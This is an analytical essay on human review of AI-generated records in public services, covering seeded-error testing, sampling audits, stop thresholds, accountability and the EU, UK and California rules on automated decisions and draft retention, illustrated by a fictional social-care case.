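Some researchers argue that oversight fails because it is badly designed work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it had any effect.

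In week nine, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could filter the conversations, share interesting ones with each other, message students and get comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written. The tutors liked the filter because they could concentrate on conversations that seemed worth reading, and they liked discussing them with each other.

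The tutors still could not see whether a particular comment made any difference, and they had no agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed treating a behaviour as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that better screens cannot fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Likewise, an organisation that reviews case notes must decide whether, for example, leaving out a daughter's visits counts as an error before it can ask reviewers to find such errors.

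Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight also depends on the people around the reviewer. Professionals learn to judge cases partly by consulting colleagues, and may do this less when software gives them a confident answer. They also need contact with the developers, who can fix faults in the software, and with the people whose cases they decide. This is plausible, and some of it is easy to try. Reviewers could spend half an hour a week comparing doubtful cases, with a developer present to explain recent changes to the software.

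Neither the tutors' study nor Banks's essay measures how many errors reviewers catch, so they are only a partial answer to Green. Better work may keep reviewers attentive without making them accurate. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 expert seminar, recommends testing different designs against each other by how many wrong outputs people detect and override. An agency that did this would also produce the evidence Green wants agencies to have before they adopt a tool.

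### When better software weakens review

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor a highly reliable system less well and may miss the few errors it makes. The remaining errors may also be harder to see.

Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 case records a month with an AI tool, and 80 of them contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 60% of these. The organisation then switches to a better model that makes only 20 serious errors a month, but the reviewers grow used to finding nothing and catch only 30%. Months later, a faulty update brings the number of errors back to 80.

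| | Old model | Better model | After a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with a serious error | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 48 | 6 | 24 |
| Errors left in the records | 32 | 14 | 56 |

The switch cuts the number of remaining errors from 32 to 14, so people whose records the tool writes are better off, even though review has become half as effective. It would be a mistake to keep the old model just because reviewers were more alert with it.

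But the organisation is now much less protected against a bad month. After the faulty update, 56 errors remain, many more than with the old model, and the reviewers may be slow to notice the change. Even when the researchers asked them, only 18 of the 48 physicians noticed a change, although their AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

The work also becomes less rewarding. At three minutes per record, reviewing 1,000 records takes 50 hours. Reviewers find about one serious error an hour with the old model, but only about one every eight hours with the better one.

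### How long each check takes

A reviewer needs two hours to check 40 records at three minutes each, or eight hours, a full working day, at 12 minutes each. If her manager gives her two hours, the manager has chosen the three-minute check, whatever the written policy requires.

Checking ten records properly and leaving the rest may not be the best use of those two hours. If 8% of the records contain a serious error, as with the old model, 40 records contain 3.2 errors on average. Suppose a three-minute check catches 30% of errors and a 12-minute check catches 80%. These catch rates are invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

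| Plan for 40 records | Time | Errors caught, out of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 for 3 minutes each | 2 hours | 1.0 |
| A random 10 for 12 minutes each | 2 hours | 0.6 |
| The 10 riskiest for 12 minutes each | 2 hours | 1.3 |
| The 10 riskiest for 12 minutes, the rest for 3 | 3.5 hours | 1.8 |
| All 40 for 12 minutes each | 8 hours | 2.6 |

The third and fourth plans assume that the ten riskiest records contain half of the errors. Records are riskier if they mention drugs, self-harm or a child's safety, or if the audio was poor. If the organisation cannot tell which records are risky, quick checks of everything catch more errors than thorough checks of a random few. Even the eight-hour plan misses 0.6 errors in every 40 records, or about 16 in 1,000.

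Giving reviewers more time will not always help this much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, reports that people short of time relied more on automation in some studies and less in others. An organisation can test the effect of extra time by giving some reviewers three minutes and others 12 and comparing how many known errors they find.

### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

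A seeded error is a known error that someone places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The EDPS describes software, already used in airport security, that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the threat. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, written in response to the physician experiment, the consultant Neely (2026) proposes that any executive who relies on human review should run such a test.

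For case records, a tester could have the tool write a note from a fictional interview, then introduce an error, such as changing a dose or deleting a threat of self-harm. Errors copied from real notes are best, because invented ones may be too obvious. The test should include omissions as well as false statements. The software must keep the test record out of the real files even if the reviewer accepts it. Reviewers should know that some records are tests, but not which ones.

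If reviewers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Five seeded errors per reviewer are too few to judge any one reviewer, so managers should not use small tests to rank or punish people. Doing so would also give reviewers a reason to reject anything slightly unusual.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers have found 48 real errors and catch 60% of seeded ones, the total is probably about 48 ÷ 0.6 = 80, which leaves 32 undetected. The estimate will be too low if the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones.

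A second review of accepted outputs is a more direct way to look for errors that reviewers missed. A second reviewer checks a random sample of the approved records against the source, without seeing the first reviewer's comments. Unlike a sample of records the software never flagged, this sample contains only records that a reviewer has already passed. With the old model, reviewers would pass 952 of the 1,000 records without correction, and 32 of these would contain a serious error. A random sample of 300 from the 952 would include about ten of the records with serious errors.

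As with the unflagged radiology reports, finding no errors in a sample of 300 records doesn't rule out a true error rate of about 1%, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a service that handles 20,000 records a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 people with a serious error on file. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require a sample of about 3,000 records with no errors.

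Even this assumes that the second reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 60% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 records is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.7%. Adding a few known errors to her sample would show how reliable her results are. The EDPS also warns that sampling comes too late for people whose records have already led to a decision, and that it may miss errors concentrated in a small group. The sample should therefore include extra records from groups where the software may do worse, such as people who speak through an interpreter.

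Review times are easy to collect but need careful interpretation. If a reviewer approves a note in 40 seconds and the transcript would take 40 minutes to read, she has not compared the two in full. A long review time is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone. Managers can learn more by recording whether she opened the transcript and whether checks get shorter towards the end of a shift. If they turn the average review time into a target, reviewers will leave records open to meet it.

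The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because very different situations can produce the same rate. In the example, reviewers correct six of the better model's 1,000 records, an override rate of 0.6%.

| Records with a serious error, out of 1,000 | Errors caught | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (100%) | 0.6% | 0 |
| 20 | 6 (30%) | 0.6% | 14 |
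| 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0.6% | 74 |

An external audit that the EDPS cites found that Spanish police officers followed the risk assessments of VioGén, a tool for domestic violence cases, 95% of the time. This could mean that the tool was nearly always right or that the officers rarely questioned it. To find out, someone has to examine a sample of the cases in which the officers agreed with the tool.

A high override rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers may be replacing right answers with wrong ones. The physicians must have done this in the first block, where they scored 81% with an AI that was right in 90% of cases. A second reviewer should check some of the overrides as well. If reviewers record a judgement before they see the software's output, the organisation can also count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* uses this to measure automation bias.

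Organizations should not rely on reviewers alone to notice when the software gets worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for shifts in a system's results across many patients, but this might not have been enough in their own experiment. The AI called 60% of heart sounds abnormal in the first block, then 70%, 60% and 50%, so a chart of its answers would have looked quite stable while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Running ten recordings with known diagnoses through the system every morning would have revealed the fault at once. A tracker or note-writing tool can have a similar daily test, using a few dozen documents for which people have already agreed on the right output.

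### When to add reviewers, narrow the tool's use or stop it

An organisation can stop using a tool more easily if it has decided in advance what would make it stop. A sensible limit is the rate of serious errors that staff leave in records they write without the tool. For example, if a check of 3,000 such records finds 45 serious errors, the limit is 15 per 1,000. The thresholds below use that limit. They are a starting point, not an established standard, and an organisation should choose stricter ones where an error could kill someone or separate a family.

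| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| At most 15 serious errors left per 1,000 records, and reviewers catch at least 60% of seeded errors | Continue, and repeat the tests every quarter. |
| At most 15 left, but reviewers catch less than 60% | Continue, but add reviewers or time. Test every software update before anyone uses it, because review would not contain a bad one. |
| More than 15 left, mostly in one kind of record | Narrow the tool's use. Staff write that kind of record themselves until a new test shows improvement. |
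| More than 15 left across all kinds of record | Add reviewers or time at once, and stop using the tool if a new test within a month still exceeds the limit. |
| More than 30 left, or a dangerous error whose cause nobody can explain | Stop using the tool the same day, and recheck the records it has already produced. |

Under these rules, the organisation in the example would have stopped using the old model, which left 32 errors. It could keep the better model, which leaves 14, but would have to strengthen its review. After the bad update, which left 56, it would stop again.

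Adding a second reviewer could have brought the old model within the limit. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), leaving 13 of the 80 errors. In practice they will catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The EDPS distinguishes between having the second person check the first one's decision and having both judge the record without knowing what the other decided. Working separately is better for catching errors, since a person who sees a colleague's approval may just agree with it. It also doubles the review work, so it makes most sense for the riskiest records.

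A small sample is not enough to tell these rows apart. If a second reviewer finds four errors in 300 accepted records, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 per 1,000, which covers every row of the table. With 42 errors in 3,000 records, the range narrows to between 10 and 19 per 1,000. An organisation that can check only 300 records a month should combine several months of results before deciding that a tool is safe, as long as the software has not changed in that time. It should act sooner when the results are bad. Ten errors in the first 100 records are enough to stop using the tool while someone finds out why.

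## Assigning responsibility and keeping the evidence

Even a well-tested review misses some errors, and eventually one affects someone who wants to know who is responsible. Suppose that this time the social worker for Ruth, the 81-year-old whose AI-written note contained three errors, has nine notes to approve at the end of the day and spends two minutes on Ruth's. She corrects the sentence about tablets but leaves in the false claims that Ruth's daughter visits daily and that Ruth refuses morning care. Three days later, the team manager reads the note and denies Ruth morning care.

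### Four meanings of accountability

People who call someone "accountable" for this decision may mean any of four things.

The first is doing the check. The social worker did this when she compared the draft with what she remembered.

The second is the authority to decide. The social worker could change any word of the note, but only the manager could grant or refuse care.

The third is giving reasons to the person affected. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires a council to give Ruth a written record of its decision on whether she is eligible for care, and the reasons for it. Reasons also help to catch errors. If the council wrongly believes that Ruth's daughter visits daily, Ruth can spot and correct the mistake when the letter includes that reason, but not when it only states that she does not meet the criteria.

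The fourth is bearing the consequences. Ruth bears most of them, because she goes without help. The social worker might face her professional regulator, and the council might have to apologise and pay compensation, but the software supplier may never hear about it.

An organisation can easily give the first and fourth to the same junior employee and reserve the second for someone else. The junior employee then answers for results she had little power to change.

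### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame went to the pilots. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over at the worst moment.

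The social worker who signed Ruth's note fits this description only in part. Unlike the caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service, she had been in the room, so she could have known that nobody mentioned daily visits, and she could have deleted the sentence in a second. But she did not choose the software, set her caseload or decide how much of the time saved would go to checking. The social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute accepted full responsibility for such notes, though they did not control most of these things.

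How much blame she deserves depends on facts that someone can establish. If she had 15 minutes per note, the recording one click away and training about invented details, the error is largely hers. If the council had deleted the recording and expected nine notes in 20 minutes, it is largely the council's. Critics could object that Elish's idea gives careless professionals an excuse, and that doctors have always answered for letters their secretaries typed. That objection is fair if the person had a real chance to check, but weak if the organisation left time only to sign.

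Blame can also reach senior leaders. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions a fabrication in a West Midlands Police intelligence report prepared before a football match. The report cited an earlier match that never took place. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI, then had to correct this. He retired in January 2026 amid wider criticism of how the force had handled the match.

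### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Where the basis is contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

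An organisation cannot avoid the article by adding someone who approves everything. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some cases where a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, because the bank refused the customer. A Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, explains that the ruling applies even though a human makes the final decision.

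The judgment matters for any agency that buys risk scores. The Douglas County scores would not meet the court's test because they hardly changed any decisions. VioGén may come much closer, since Spanish police nearly always followed its assessments. However, a separate EU law with a similar rule covers the police. The SCHUFA case concerned a numerical score, and it is unclear whether a written summary could count in the same way.

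The largest recent penalty was in a more straightforward case. In October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

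People are also entitled to an explanation. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims these are a trade secret, an authority or a court must weigh the claim. According to Dutch draft guidelines, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the purpose of the explanation is to let people check whether the data are accurate and challenge the decision.

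### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the two main articles on oversight. Article 14 applies mostly to the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

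Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

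| Tool | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Tracker for recommendations to public bodies | Not on the high-risk list |
| Tool that transcribes and drafts case notes | Usually not high-risk, unless it also evaluates the person for a listed purpose |
| Software that assesses whether someone qualifies for public benefits or services | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Police software that estimates someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, or judges the reliability of evidence | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
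| Radiology software that an outside body must certify as a medical device | High-risk, with duties from 2 August 2028 |

A child protection score like those used in Pennsylvania does not fit neatly into any of the listed uses, a surprising gap given the score's possible consequences.

Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone's assessment. A supplier might claim this exemption for software that summarises benefit applications. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Suppliers who use the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, though they now have to provide less information, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into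 force*.

The labelling duty in Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, may affect trackers. Organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that publishes an AI-drafted progress report without a label is therefore relying on its review, and should be able to show that the review took place.

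### The UK rules

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions on its own, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which most social care files contain. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

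A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The parallel rules for the police, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also require anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The most recent detailed guidance is a draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the test is whether the human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. In mid-November the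 ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The four safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule fills part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case (1976), an education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

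Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. This seems right, but it is an argument about how courts should apply the duty. Courts also intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because further questions would have been sensible.

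### Tools that fall outside the rules

If a tracker wrongly marks Grenfell recommendation 60 as complete, the mistake could affect every disabled tenant in a tower block. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply, because marking a recommendation complete is not a decision about an identifiable person. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply either.

Ruth's case is outside the laws on automated decisions too. The software recommended nothing, and a manager with full authority read the note and decided. That is probably meaningful involvement, even though one of his two reasons was a sentence the software had made up. These laws focus on who makes the decision, so they largely fail to cover a tool that gives that person false facts.

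Ordinary data protection law still covers the note. Personal data must be accurate, and Ruth can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. These rights apply no matter how the council wrote the note, but they help only if she learns what it contains.

A tool can also come under the rules as it gains functions. A case-documentation tool that starts to rank families by urgency is profiling them. In advice from October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that agencies may select cases by computer without a specific law if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully assesses each case. A later document in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen adds that nothing significant should happen to the person before that assessment, and that people should be able to know about the selection. A family at the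 bottom of the list may never be assessed, so the organisation needs to watch for delay as a consequence of the ranking.

### What an organisation should be able to show

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It is a self-assessment and explicitly not a test of legal compliance, but it gives a good idea of what an investigator might ask for. The table restates some of its items as claims that organisations commonly make, with the evidence that would support them.

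| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers can overrule the software. | The task description says so. The organisation records and analyses every override. |
| They have enough time. | Each shift has a maximum workload, and reviewers do no other tasks while they review. |
| They know where the software fails. | Training uses known failures, and the organisation revisits its review procedure after each update. |
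| Serious decisions get extra care. | Two people judge independently, and a written rule settles disagreements. |
| Someone can stop the system. | A named operator can halt it without fear of reprisal. |
| We check that review works. | Auditors examine a set share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. |
| We learn from mistakes. | After each failure there is an analysis of its causes, and the organisation can point to what it changed. |

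The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) as a consultation draft in March 2025. The draft suggests that an organisation's data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. It also suggests that the organisation should track complaints and objections. It says responsibility "should not lie with the assessor alone" and cites a warning by the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner that reviewers can end up blamed for a bad decision to use an algorithm. The final version, published in July 2025, leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when someone is substantially affected, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making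 with AI* (2025).

Keeping evidence can weaken review. The Polish employment advisers who rarely overrode their software had a handbook telling them that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. A log that records only overrides makes it look as if only disagreement needs explaining. Recording acceptances in the same detail, and telling staff what the log is for, should reduce this effect.

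### Draft One and California's SB 524

AI-drafted police reports are an example of what happens when part of this evidence disappears. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to draft the report. At launch, the model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it.

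In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the first draft, so once the officer had moved the text into the final report, nobody could tell which sentences the software had written. Axon chose not to keep drafts because, as one of its product managers had explained at a public event, it wanted to spare police and prosecutors extra "disclosure headaches". Prosecutors may have to hand stored drafts to the defence.

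Suppose a report states that a man "reached for his waistband", and the video does not show it. If the officer wrote the sentence, it bears on his honesty, but if the software wrote it, it bears on how carefully he read the draft and on every other report the software has produced. Unless the software's draft is kept, nobody can check who wrote the sentence, so a dishonest officer can blame the software and an honest one cannot clear himself. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police not to send them AI-written reports because they feared that officers would overlook errors.

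Axon replied that officers remain responsible for every report and must review and approve it. It said police forces have traditionally kept only the final report, and that its system permanently logs each use of Draft One. The recording is normally kept as well.

The comparison with older practice is weaker than it looks, because an officer who types a report himself writes both the sentences he keeps and the ones he deletes. When AI writes the draft, it matters what the officer accepted from it. The log shows that he used the software but not what it wrote. The recording can show whether a statement is true, but only the draft shows whether the officer or the software wrote it. Running the software again would not recover the draft, because language models can produce different text each time and the company updates them.

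California's SB 524, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires police to keep the first draft of any official report written wholly or partly with AI for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Suppliers may not sell the information or use it for their own purposes. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's own statement. This answers a reasonable part of Axon's concern, because a defence lawyer cannot treat an error in the draft as something the officer once said.

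The signature adds little by itself, because an officer can sign without checking, as the social worker did. The retention requirement is more useful because it lets a defence lawyer or an auditor compare the two versions, and a force can use the comparisons to find out how often its officers change anything. But SB 524 does not require anyone to compare the versions.

### How long to keep drafts and recordings

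Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete drafts. A 500-word draft takes about 3 kilobytes, so the first drafts of all 1.5 million meeting summaries from Justice Transcribe would need less than 5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If each meeting lasted an hour, compressed audio of them all would take about 22 terabytes, roughly the capacity of one large hard drive.

Privacy is a better reason to delete drafts and recordings. A first draft may falsely state that someone had suicidal thoughts, and the longer the draft is kept, the more likely it is that a colleague will copy it or a thief will steal it. A recording also captures relatives and children who were at home. The GDPR and its UK version require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it.

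Both keeping everything forever and deleting a draft as soon as someone signs would therefore be hard to defend. A reasonable compromise is to store drafts outside the case file, where caseworkers cannot mistake them for the record, and to open them only for a complaint, a court case or an audit. Where the record could be used to imprison someone or remove a child, the draft should be kept as long as the record, as in California.

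For routine notes, the council can delete the draft and the recording once the time for a challenge has passed. In England, people normally have 12 months to complain to the ombudsman for councils and social care. If that seems too long to keep a recording made in someone's home, the council could delete the audio once the person has read and confirmed the note. If someone complains, the council should delete nothing from that case until the complaint is settled.

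### A decision record

The record below has seven fields for the original decision and one for what happened after a challenge. The software can fill in most of the first four automatically. The entries show Ruth's case after her daughter complained.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source record | Recording of the home visit on 12 October 2026 (58 minutes) and its transcript. Deletion suspended on 2 November because of the complaint. |
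| AI output and version | The unedited first draft. Name and version of the note-taking tool, its language model and the council's template. |
| What the reviewer saw | The draft, for two minutes. Transcript and recording were available but not opened. Eight other notes were waiting. |
| Changes | Sentence on tablets corrected. "Her daughter visits every day" and "She refuses morning care" accepted. |
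| Decision and reasons | 15 October: morning care refused, because the daughter visits daily and Ruth declines help. The manager read the approved note and did not contact Ruth. |
| Name and authority | Note approved by the social worker, who may change any part of it. Care refused by the team manager, who may grant or refuse it. Both named in full. |
| Route for challenge | The decision letter gave the reasons and the phone number of a senior manager who had no part in the decision. After that, the ombudsman. |
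| Outcome | 6 November: the senior manager listened to the recording and phoned Ruth. The daughter visits about once a month. Care granted from 8 a.m. Note corrected and sent again to everyone who had the old one. |

An investigator who had only the final note would find a false sentence above the social worker's signature and might conclude that she had invented it. The first draft shows that she did not. The full record protects her better than the final note alone, although it also shows that she made the mistake of not opening the transcript. It also shows that the manager refused care to an 81-year-old without a phone call.

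The same fields work for a recommendation tracker. The source record is the recommendation and the evidence of progress. The "what the reviewer saw" field records whether the person who closed the recommendation opened that evidence. The closure files at Australia's NIAA could not show this.

The full record is worth keeping when someone could reasonably ask for the reasons behind a decision. For other decisions, such as routine bookings or changes of theme, a log of the output, the version and the person who approved it is enough.

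### Who answers for what

DLA Piper points out that a supplier can make oversight possible, but the organisation using the software controls most of what makes oversight effective, such as who reviews, how long they have and how managers measure productivity. A contract should therefore settle what evidence the supplier will provide, whether the organisation can reconstruct a decision and how it will learn about updates.

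| Who | Duties | In Ruth's case, answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Disclose known kinds of error. Announce updates before they take effect. Provide logs that include the first draft. | The invented visits, and any failure to warn that the tool invents such details |
| Reviewer | Check the draft against the source. Correct it. Report when there is too little time to do so. | Approving a sentence she could have checked, as far as she had time |
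| Manager | Set workloads that leave time for checking. Look beyond the note before refusing help. Give specific reasons. | The nine notes, and the refusal without a call |
| Organisation | Choose and test the tool, and stop it if necessary. Keep the evidence. Put mistakes right. | Everything owed to Ruth, whoever made the mistake |

Ruth should not have to work out which of them was at fault. The council owes her the care, the correction and the apology, and it can take up the invented sentence with the vendor afterwards. The ICO takes the same view in *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), a report on online advertising. It says that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility to an AI system, and that it needs evidence from its suppliers because assurances in a contract are not enough.

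Inside the council, the first response to a failure should be to look for its cause. The EDPS asks for "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". For Ruth's note, that means searching other notes for family visits nobody mentioned, and finding out how many notes staff approve in two minutes. The Dutch authority's draft similarly says that reviewers should not be punished for making a mistake, but that the organisation still has to assess the quality of their work and that wrong decisions can have consequences for them. A council could apply this by disciplining a reviewer only if the record shows that she had the time, the source and the authority to correct the error. The record would also show if she had all three and still approved every note within ten seconds for months.
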